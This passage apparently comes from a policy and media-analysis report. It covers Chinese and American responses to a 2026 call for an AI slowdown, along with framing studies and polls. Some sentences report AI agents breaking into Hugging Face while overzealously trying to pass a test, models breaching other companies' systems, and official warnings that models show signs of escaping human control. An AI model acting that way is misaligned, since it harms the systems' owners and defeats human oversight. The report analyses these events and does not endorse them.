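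| Global Times | People's Daily, the party's main newspaper | The Chinese public, and foreigners in an English edition | Lower; its writers often go further than officials do |
| Beijing Review | A state publisher of material for foreigners | Foreigners | Low; outsiders write some of its essays |

Analysts read opinion pieces in Chinese state media as signals because editors can't stray far from the party's line on foreign affairs, and because the party sometimes uses an editorial to announce a decision. On 26 April 1989 a People's Daily editorial called the student protests in Beijing "turmoil", a sign that the leadership would not give way. Few articles are that clear. An angry column may express only its writer's anger, but an argument that appears in several publications in the same week probably had official encouragement.

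Reuters and *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, both called the main Global Times reply to Amodei an editorial. But the Chinese text, as Beijing Daily reposted it, lacks the label that the Global Times puts on its editorials. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a commentary that circulated on WeChat. The reply therefore probably carries less weight than the foreign coverage suggested.

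### The replies to Amodei

Three replies appeared within two days of the essay. In Entman's terms they look like this:

| | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times commentary | America is holding back China's AI and keeping China out of global AI governance | Washington's wish to keep its monopoly | "Hypocritical and short-sighted" | Joint governance that includes China (implied) |
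| China Daily editorial | American limits on China are spreading from chips to software | Chinese competition, and pressure on the companies from Washington | "Self-serving" | Cooperation on dangers that neither country can manage alone |
| Foreign Ministry spokesman | Confrontation is disrupting global AI governance | People who spread talk of threats | It serves nobody's interests | None stated |

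All three replies mainly address Amodei's discussion of a Chinese lead rather than of AI outrunning human control. The Global Times commentary doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face or the proposal for outside evaluators, the parts of his essay least related to China.

In the Chinese text, though, the writer accepts that rapid progress in AI has "indeed" brought safety risks, ethical hazards and a crisis of technology out of control, and calls this a problem for all humanity. The Reuters report in The Straits Times omits that sentence, so a foreign reader could easily take the commentary for a simple denial. The newspaper's reporters kept making both points that week. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, argued that winning a race wouldn't make the shared risks disappear. Three days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives'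 calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) called concern about safety legitimate but described the executives' proposal as a bid for market dominance.

The combination is older than Amodei's essay. In July a commentator in Science and Technology Daily, another official newspaper, objected to an American congressman calling China the "super villain" of AI, and ended by asking the two countries to manage the risks together. The same commentator treated American limits on releasing powerful models as an attempt to keep other countries behind. Washington may therefore find it hard to convince Beijing that its precautions are meant for safety.

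The Foreign Ministry's reply is more ambiguous than the English reports suggest. In *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the spokesman Guo Jiakun condemns "fearmongering", apparently in answer to the proposal for a slowdown. But according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, a Reuters journalist had asked Guo about both the call to slow down and the claim that a Chinese lead could threaten national security. In Chinese, Guo spoke of people "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". He may have meant only claims that China is a threat, in which case he took no position on whether AI could escape control.

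Another part of the Chinese state did address that question on the same day. A standards body working under the internet regulator published a new version of China's AI safety framework, which says that AI is showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement. It also says that whether AI's development might outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". The new version probably wasn't a reply to Amodei, since the two earlier versions also came out in September. The first, in 2024, already mentioned AI that might copy itself and try to take control from people.

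### The disagreement about what comes first

The Global Times argues that China supplies too much of the world's AI for anyone to leave it out, and that trying to do so would make a loss of control more likely. Amodei would accept much of this, since he also thinks American companies can't slow down for long if Chinese ones continue. But he wants to restrict chips first and then negotiate from a stronger position, while the Chinese writers want China to help write the rules from the start.

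Xiang Ligang, another expert in the Global Times report, calls it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while limiting its access to chips. The Cold War treaties show that a government can do both, but Beijing has some reason to distrust the order of Amodei's steps. In a passage that People's Daily Online quotes, Amodei hopes to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most in geopolitics. If serious talks began only at the end of that period, China might have little left to bargain with. But Amodei said his steps could overlap, and starting talks now would remove much of this objection.

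China Daily's editors put the complaint well when they compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". They are less convincing about motives. The passages in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describe "a coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. They offer little evidence of coordination beyond three rivals agreeing in public. The claim about investors is also doubtful, given speculation that the essay would hurt Anthropic's share sale.

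China's commerce ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that this treats an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump had just rejected slowing down. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports a Chinese reply that both American camps want to contain China. On this view, Americans are containing China whether they support or oppose a slowdown, so no American proposal could count as evidence against it.

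The Global Times was also inconsistent about Amodei's politics. The headline of its commentary placed him in America's "tech right". Two days later, the paper's *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) said he had urged people to support Kamala Harris and appeared to be a registered Democrat.

### Hu Xijin and the brain without a body

Hu Xijin, who edited the Global Times until 2021 and now writes as a private commentator, describes the danger of AI in much stronger terms than the official replies do. In a post of 13 September he writes that AI is becoming self-aware and shows signs of betraying humanity, but he treats this as an American problem. He says American AI is an enormous brain with a feeble body, because power stations, factories and practical uses haven't kept up with the chips. He compares it to a narcissist who sits at home with nothing to do and eventually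 makes trouble. He argues that Chinese AI has a body because it is already used in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals, and 602 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of 2025.

Hu has turned the different-goals argument into a theory of safety, but the theory doesn't work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they were trying too hard to pass a test, not because they were idle. An AI that helps run a power grid can also do more harm if it goes wrong than an idle one can.

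The next day, Hu (2026) granted in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (roughly, "Amodei wants to make the frontier slowdown a cage for China's AI") that Amodei sincerely wants to deal with AI that is getting out of hand, but wrote that he also wants to hold back Chinese competitors. That is more plausible than China Daily's version, though Hu writes that there are dark things in Amodei's heart. People in China are worried about the technology too. Hu mentions that nearly everyone he knows who uses the AI agent OpenClaw installs it on a separate computer, in case it steals their bank passwords.

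### Beijing Review on the race metaphor

After the Washington summit, Beijing Review published a calmer essay by the Brazilian sociologist Edemilson Paraná, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real and that neither country will simply choose cooperation over competition. He objects to the word "race" because it leaves out the universities, supply chains and open-source projects that cross borders, and because it helps American companies argue for data centres and light regulation. He notes that OpenAI has described AI as a race that the United States "can and must win".

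His main argument is that using the word can bring about what it describes. If each side assumes that the other will use any pause to get ahead, both will hurry. American chip controls push China to make its own chips, China's progress alarms Washington, and Washington tightens the controls. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each country's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. It can get worse even if neither government wants it to.

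Paraná's argument is sound, and close to the warning by Rendall and colleagues that talk of a race could start one. But the examples of race rhetoric are American. Paraná presents China mostly as a country that makes progress and responds to pressure, although Chinese leaders also talk about competition in technology.

Paraná wants regular talks, a way to report serious incidents and a shared understanding of where people must stay in control. These measures would help in a crisis, when one government might mistake an accident for an attack, but they would do little about the chip controls or the fear of falling behind, which keep the cycle going.

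The essay is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, because a foreign academic wrote it for foreign readers. It does show that the editors were willing to present China as a partner in managing the danger.

### Qiushi on human survival

The Qiushi essay of November 2026, "What practical challenches does global AI governance face?", matters more. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself so fast that it soon far surpasses people, could even threaten human survival. Coxon and Amodei had expressed essentially the same fear two months earlier, and the essay does not accuse people who raise it of doing so for commercial gain.

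Matt Sheehan called the Qiushi essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi has that authority largely because officials read it to find out how the party wants them to think and talk about a subject. After this essay, a provincial official or a regulator can raise the possibility of human extinction without sounding like an American alarmist.

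Sheehan is judging the essay's language, and an essay in Qiushi, which publishes scholars as well as leaders, doesn't commit the government to anything. The essay is also about global governance, on which Beijing has its own proposals to promote. A danger to all humanity is a good reason for international rules, and China wants a large part in writing them.

### A Hong Kong editorial

Shortly before the September summit, The Standard, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, published an editorial unlike what China Daily usually publishes. The Standard isn't a party newspaper, although under the 2020 national security law its editors can't ignore Beijing's wishes. The paper accepted the warnings by Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton and asked Trump and Xi for a binding agreement on strict containment of models that improve themselves, joint early warning of AI-driven cyber and biological threats,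 and independent audits before the most capable models are released.

China Daily cites the American companies' wish to keep investors enthusiastic as a reason to distrust them. The Standard is more inclined to believe them, because the pressure of trillion-dollar share sales explains why companies that see the danger can't stop by themselves. It also blames both governments, saying they risk a "reckless sprint" out of fear of each other.

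The editorial doesn't address the hardest questions. It doesn't mention chip controls, which China Daily treats as a central grievance. Like Friedman, it appeals to Cold War nuclear treaties without explaining how either country would check that the other had contained anything. Still, it shows that an editor in a Chinese city could publish nearly all of the case for restraint without first attacking the Americans who made it.

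### Thorbecke on Chinese companies

Catherine Thorbecke, who writes about Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, looks mainly at what Chinese companies have done. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Several large Chinese companies then changed their habits within weeks:

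- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with tests by outsiders for the most serious risks. No other major Chinese AI company had done that before.
- DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing it in stages.

Thorbecke argues that the party is obsessed with control and has little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten that control. This is the best reason to take the Chinese statements seriously, because it doesn't require anyone in Beijing to care about foreigners. But a party that fears losing control may worry most about chatbots that criticise it, and a model that avoids every forbidden subject can still be good at breaking into computers.

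She also thinks the new safety work weakens the American argument that China makes a slowdown impossible. It does so only slightly, because that argument concerns speed, and a company can publish a long safety report without delaying its next model. Moonshot's decision is better evidence, because the company gave up an ability that some customers would have wanted. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to train some of that ability back into it.

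Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. That is too simple given the Qiushi essay, and Guo's remark in September may not have been such a dismissal either.

### Real concern or diplomacy

In the diplomatic reading, Beijing talks about runaway AI because this helps it ask for a say in international AI rules and present chip controls as an obstacle to safety. Lim (2026), in the Straits Times column *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, accepts that Beijing is willing to deal with the risks but says Beijing wants to help set the standards as an equal. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes also fits this reading. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the Chinese institute's main job was to represent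 China abroad and that it didn't appear to be set up to test models at home.

AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an opinion piece from a conservative think tank in Washington, accuses China of covertly stirring up American opposition to data centres. But when the heads of three leading American AI companies said in September that they were willing to slow down, Chinese state newspapers attacked the proposal, which suggests that slowing America down is not Beijing's main aim. The newspapers may have understood that praise from Beijing would have ended the proposal's chances in Washington, but American chip controls are a simpler explanation for the attacks.

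The other reading is that at least some Chinese officials are worried. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, collects official statements that support this reading, including one from October 2023 backing an international institution to govern AI. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners, but the statements are genuine. They also show that Beijing didn't invent its interest in AI safety to answer Amodei.

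The audience for these statements is a better guide to whether the concern is real than the number of statements. If the talk of danger were meant only for diplomats, most of it should appear in English. But the Global Times admitted the danger in Chinese, in a commentary that spread on WeChat, and Qiushi writes for the party's own officials, so some of the concern is probably real. A government can fear something and also use it in a negotiation, as Washington does with Chinese hacking, so it is more useful to ask how much Beijing would give up because of its concern.

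The clearest evidence against the diplomatic reading would be a decision to stop or delay a leading Chinese model because it failed a test for loss of control. China's economic planning agency announced in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system. If the law requires loss-of-control tests and lets a regulator block a release, the diplomatic reading will become much harder to defend. A law that mostly repeats existing rules on content would support that reading.

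If China stopped only foreigners from downloading its best open-weight models, it would probably be protecting its technology. A limit that also applied to Chinese users, and covered only models with dangerous abilities, would look much more like a safety measure.

China could also tell Washington about a serious failure of a Chinese AI system before foreigners discovered it. A government interested only in appearances would avoid doing so because it would be embarrassing. Nearly all the incidents in this debate so far have been American, partly because American companies have disclosed them.

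The chip controls are likely to stay, so they provide another test of Beijing's motives. If Beijing keeps testing its models and talking about incidents while Washington refuses to sell it better chips, it presumably wants safety for its own sake. If it drops the subject as soon as a deal on chips falls through, Sheehan's advice to end the talks would apply.

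## How common these arguments are in the news, and what they do to readers

Individual articles can't show how often newspapers make an argument, but researchers have published several large counts of English-language press coverage of AI. These show how much of the coverage was about competition or danger before the dispute of 2026 began. Most of the counts mix news with opinion, and none covers the dispute itself, since the newest collection of articles ends in September 2024.

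### Counting words

The simplest method is a dictionary count, in which a researcher lists words that signal a certain way of talking about AI and a program counts the articles that contain them. CSET looked for the language of competition in more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, Foreign Affairs and Defense One, a site about the American military. The number of articles with such language rose, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015 because overall coverage of AI grew faster.

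In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They counted an article as using the competition frame if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". Three other word lists covered killer robots, mass unemployment and AI as an economic gold rush.

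| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Year of its highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four arguments, but even in 2020 it appeared in only 1.3 percent of the articles that mentioned AI. This figure understates how common it was in newspapers, because 43 percent of the AI articles came from three services that distribute press releases, and a company announcing a new product has little reason to mention China.

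The New York Times supplied about 3 percent of the AI articles. It used competition language in 105 of its AI articles, or roughly 3 percent, which is about twice the overall rate. But it used killer-robot language in 121, so the main finding, that competition was the leading frame, doesn't hold for the most prominent newspaper in the collection. The collection didn't include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post.

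The program also missed many framed articles. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles in which it had found no frame and decided that six should have counted. If the same 2.4 percent applies to all of the roughly 122,000 unmatched articles, the program missed about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. Six articles are too few for a precise estimate, but the true number of framed articles could easily be double the published one.

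A dictionary count also can't measure what a writer thinks of the race. The program would catch the articles by Cowen and Brands, which both have "AI Arms Race" in their headlines, but it would also catch an article whose writer denied there was an arms race. A strict 20-character rule would miss Ferguson's headline, "AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History", because there are 23 characters between "AI" and "Arms", although the article itself would probably contain a match.

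CSET's first study partly addressed this problem by recording why a writer used the language. Most articles used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for action or to criticise the idea of a race. Both of these uses were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion, than in Reuters. The Americans most often associated with calls for action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. This fits Transformer's account of lobbying, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

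These counts are even less useful for measuring fear of extinction. Imbrie and colleagues put "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" on the same list as "autonomous weapons", so articles about an AI escaping human control and articles about a drone were both counted under killer robots. The competition list similarly combined rivalry between companies with rivalry between countries.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, looked more directly at the United States and China. They compared 3,055 texts from The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, partly by hand and partly with a program that recognises the names of people, companies and countries. Both newspapers described AI as having great potential, but The Washington Post was more critical of the technology, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a source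 of economic growth and global influence.

Comparing two newspapers can't show whether national culture, ownership or newsroom habits caused the difference. Both papers had owners from the technology industry. Alibaba bought the South China Morning Post in 2016, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought The Washington Post, the more critical paper, in 2013.

### The change after ChatGPT

All of these figures come from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Coverage of AI rose tenfold. Articles quoted or mentioned experts and political leaders more, and linked AI more closely with danger.

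Their method uses a program to label the kind of situation each sentence describes and the part each participant plays in it. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the situation is a warning, the artists give it, and the images are its subject. Unlike a dictionary count, the program can therefore distinguish people who warn about AI from an AI system that warns people about something else, such as a storm. But it analyzes each sentence separately, so it can't follow an argument from premise to conclusion.

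The tenfold rise may be somewhat overstated, because the articles came from Google searches, which seem to favour recent results. Reprints shouldn't have inflated it, though, because Ryazanov and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which made up almost a third of the pages the searches first returned.

### Asking a language model for the moral

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to measure what lesson a news article teaches. They collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, which came up in the same search but were mainly about something else, served as a comparison.

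The method has three steps:

1. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each read an article and state its moral in one sentence.
2. They reduce the sentence to a few keywords.
3. The researchers sort some of the keywords into two groups. "Risk", "safety", "ethics" and "security" count as caution, while "progress", "growth" and "opportunity" count as innovation.

North American articles stressed scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed more than articles from other regions, and cooperation and competitiveness less. They were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. But North American articles were more negative in general. The models rated about 33 percent of the region's AI articles as negative, against 13 to 15 percent elsewhere, and the comparison articles were even more negative, at about 41 percent. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this negativity,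 the gap in caution fell to 5 points. They concluded that most of the gap reflects the general negativity of North American news rather than a special worry about AI.

That conclusion is plausible, but the adjustment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The researchers asked the models whether each story represented AI positively, negatively or neutrally. The models will usually rate an article that warns about AI as negative, so adjusting for the rating removes some of the caution the researchers were trying to explain. For the comparison articles, the rating doesn't mean much because those articles hardly mention AI.

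The two models also gave different results. Given the same articles, GPT-4o had about half Gemini's odds of producing a cautionary keyword, a gap nearly as large as the one between North American and Chinese newspapers. Piper and Pearman ran every article through both models and found the regional gap with each, so the difference between models doesn't undermine the comparison between regions. The absolute level of caution is much less reliable, because a different model would probably produce a different figure.

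The list of keywords is the bigger problem for the arguments about China. A hypothetical column with the moral "A country that lets a rival take the lead puts its security at risk" might have the keywords "security" and "risk". Another with the moral "Rivals share a responsibility to control a technology that threatens both" might have "responsibility" and "cooperation". Both would count as caution, although the first makes the race argument and the second makes the shared-danger argument.

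The Chinese part of the sample is also narrow, with 986 AI articles from the South China Morning Post and 700 from China Daily. All were written in English, and China Daily is mainly for foreigners. So the finding that Chinese coverage was more hopeful is weak evidence about what most people in China read. Chinese-language coverage may differ, since the Global Times commentary on Amodei admitted more danger in Chinese than foreigners saw in the English reports.

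To find out how common the arguments themselves are, someone would have to read each article and mark every argument it makes. In unsigned editorials from September 2026, the Washington Free Beacon made the motive argument, Hong Kong's The Standard made the shared-danger argument, and China Daily made both. Giving each article only one label would miss one of China Daily's arguments. Three editorials are far too few to show what newspapers in general think, and none of these papers is a large American or British daily.

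### McInerney on race in the other sense

Counting can also miss a phrase's associations. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article in the journal Big Data & Society, Kerry McInerney argues that American writing about an AI arms race repeats much older fears of Asia. McInerney collected the material in 2022 and 2023 through daily news alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race", then analysed the language closely.

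One pattern is to describe the rivalry as a clash of civilisations. McInerney quotes a commentator who traces China's advantage in AI to Confucius and writes that Chinese citizens accept limits on their freedom with "a docility that surprises Western observers". If the conflict comes from what Chinese people are like, no agreement between governments can end it. The other pattern is the "yellow peril", a nineteenth-century European and American fear that Asians would overrun the West. McInerney thinks this fear has become attached to technology.

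At least some American hostility toward economic rivals doesn't depend on the rival being a dictatorship. The best evidence is the panic about Japanese industry in the 1980s. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, yet politicians and journalists described its success in much the same terms as they now describe China's. The hostility also spread to people who had nothing to do with Japan. In Detroit in 1982, two men beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death because they believed people like him were to blame for Americans losing their jobs in the car industry.

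McInerney sees the same confusion of Chinese people with the Chinese state in the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because a programme to catch people spying for China would probably charge many people with ties to China. The same investigation found that the programme expanded from economic espionage to cases with almost any connection to China, which suggests bias more strongly.

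A close reading like McInerney's can show that an image appears in influential texts, where it comes from and what assumptions lie behind it. It can't show how common the image is, especially since the alerts searched for arms-race language. Nor does it show that a particular claim about China is false. A columnist can argue that the Communist Party would misuse superintelligence without implying anything about Chinese people, as many Chinese dissidents do. Readers can check whether a columnist is writing about a government, which makes choices and can sign agreements, or about a national character.

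### The first experiment on arms-race messages

None of this shows whether readers change their minds. An experiment can, by giving different messages to similar groups of people and comparing their answers, but few researchers have run one on these arguments. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that about one in eight used a survey experiment. AGI was almost absent from these studies.

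Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran the earliest experiment that bears closely on the columns. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more, and the rest were each told they would read one of three short news articles:

- In the nationalist article, a senior security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
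- The article on the risks of an arms race quoted Elon Musk and warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- The article on common humanity gave the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

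On average, respondents weakly supported both more military AI and cooperation. Those who wanted more military AI were hardly less likely to want cooperation (the correlation was −0.05). Many evidently didn't see the two as alternatives, though columnists usually present them that way.

The only clear effect was that the article with Musk's warning reduced support for military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the online version of the chapter, gives the reduction as 27 percent, while Zhang and Dafoe's summary describes it as slight. The two descriptions fit best if the figure means about a quarter of a point on the scale of agreement rather than 27 percentage points.

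Even that effect calls for some caution, because testing three articles on two statements gave six chances to find one. If none of the articles had any effect and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in four. It is also odd that Musk's warning had an effect and Hawking's didn't, since both articles warned of catastrophic war. Perhaps the appeal to humanity distracted people from the warning, or perhaps the difference was due to chance.

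The nationalist article changed nothing, but even the people who read no article had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measures only what an extra nationalist message does to people who have just heard about a race. The idea of a race might still persuade people who hadn't thought of one.

### Whether extinction headlines distract people

Many critics of extinction warnings say these warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. One group saw five headlines with their opening lines about catastrophic risk, another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers started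 from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is a noticeable effect for five headlines, but too small to convince a sceptic. In every group, people were still more worried about present harms than about extinction, both when asked what AI could do and when asked what was likely to happen.

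The results on distraction are less tidy than the title suggests:

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
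| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these effects are the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though only the +0.18 is clearly distinguishable from chance after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. The −0.42 is in the direction critics would predict, but it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same correction, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so it probably rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

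The second experiment's results may have differed by chance, or because half of the participants were British. Its participants also rated only one present harm, while those in the third experiment rated all of them and so may have given steadier answers. On balance, Hoes and Gilardi are right that these arguments do not consistently distract individual readers from present harms.

The critics' claim was also about institutions. An editor has limited space on the front page, and a foundation or a parliament has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in its review of the experiment, which it discusses alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. A reader can worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can fund work on both, so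 the experiment leaves this part of the claim open.

The experiments also ran between February and June 2024, more than two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Headlines about AI risk might affect people more now that there have been real victims.

### From headlines to columns

Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing opinion articles next, which have more room to persuade readers than headlines do. They pointed to *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), an experiment by Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby in which reading a single op-ed moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Much of the change was still there a month later, and Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts.

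None of those op-eds was about AI, but there is no obvious reason why Friedman or Thiessen would be much less persuasive than other columnists. The experiment overstates a column's effect in ordinary life, because participants were given the column to read. Most people never see a given column, and those who do often agree with the writer already. They may also read the opposite view the next day, which would undo some of the effect.

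Years of coverage may influence readers more than any one article. *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China* (2020) finds a strong correlation between the tone of The New York Times's reporting on China and American views of the country, as measured in 101 surveys. The researchers say that their analysis isn't causal, and events such as the 1989 killings in Beijing would make both the coverage and public opinion more negative, even among people who don't read the paper.

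### Polls and the price in the question

Pollsters ask about the race and about safety in very different ways. In *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, without mentioning any drawbacks. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* is also about the value of leadership.

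Other polls asked about AI safety alongside a possible drawback, such as falling behind China. Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, ran an earlier poll that TIME reported in 2024.

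| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important American leadership in AI is | 43% said extremely or very important |
| RAND | The importance of American leadership in AI | A majority called it crucial |
| Gallup, 2025 | Safety rules with slower progress, or the fastest progress with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter regulation, even if America might lose its lead to China | A majority chose regulation |
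| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | A careful approach, or moving as fast as possible to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |

Advocates of racing can accurately quote the first two rows, and advocates of pacing the other three. The answers don't contradict each other. Most people want their country to lead, but a question that mentions no trade-off doesn't show what they would give up for it. The polls with a trade-off are therefore better evidence about policy. The largest majority came from a Gallup poll whose sponsor wants America to win, which also counts in these polls' favour.

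But trade-off questions also frame the issue, as "lives saved" and "lives lost" did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. "A careful approach" sounds sensible even without details, and few people would admit to favouring speed with fewer safety rules. The Change Research question presents the loss only as a possibility, whereas commentators who make the race argument say it would be permanent. Adding that claim to the question would almost certainly reduce support for regulation, while adding Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone would probably increase it.

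People's behavior is a further check on what they tell pollsters. RAND notes that after DeepSeek's release in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores. Evidently, many Americans who want their country to beat China in AI are happy to use Chinese AI if it is good and free.

The trade-off also depends on people thinking America has a lead to lose, and many don't. In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, about 46 percent of respondents asked about the United States rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, and 52 percent of those asked about China said the same of its research. By June 2026, Pew found that three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced as thought the United States was, though many weren't sure. The two surveys asked different questions, so the results don't measure a trend exactly.

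The public is wrong to think that China leads on the most capable models, since Chinese models were then several months behind. Some respondents may have been thinking of robots and factories, where China is ahead. Others may have heard years of warnings that America could fall behind and concluded that it already had. People who believe China is ahead don't think America has a lead to lose, so part of the majority for regulation may come from people who don't think they would be giving anything up.

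## How politicians respond

The polls gave American politicians some room to support a slowdown, but the people running the government didn't want one. In September 2026 President Trump and most senior Republicans answered Amodei's essay with the race argument. Vice-President Vance and David Sacks added the motive argument. Several Democrats said the danger was shared and asked for a treaty with China. The different-goals argument, which would have made a slowdown look less risky, hardly came up. By late November, though, Trump was talking about "joint guardrails" with Xi.

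### Trump, Cruz, Johnson and Bessent

On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, a reporter asked Trump about slowing down. AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." This is Thiessen's argument, but it leaves out the most important step, the reason a lost lead would be permanent. Trump also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. That separate claim is doubtful, since the models that broke into other companies' systems in July came from the country in the lead.

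Trump was blunter the next day. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his posts, in which he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres. In a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, he called the warnings "a hoax". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". It's a fair question, but it weakens his own case, because if strict rules would ruin the companies, asking for them is a poor way to make money, unless the companies expect to get weak ones.

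Senator Ted Cruz of Texas drew brief attention for saying he preferred "American killer robots" to Chinese ones, as CBS News reported. He explained his reasoning in the rest of his answer, which appears in El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. Cruz said that most technology leaders put America about six months ahead of China. He argued that if the government closed the industry down, China would catch up in six months and then build a large lead, leaving America without the tools to defend itself.

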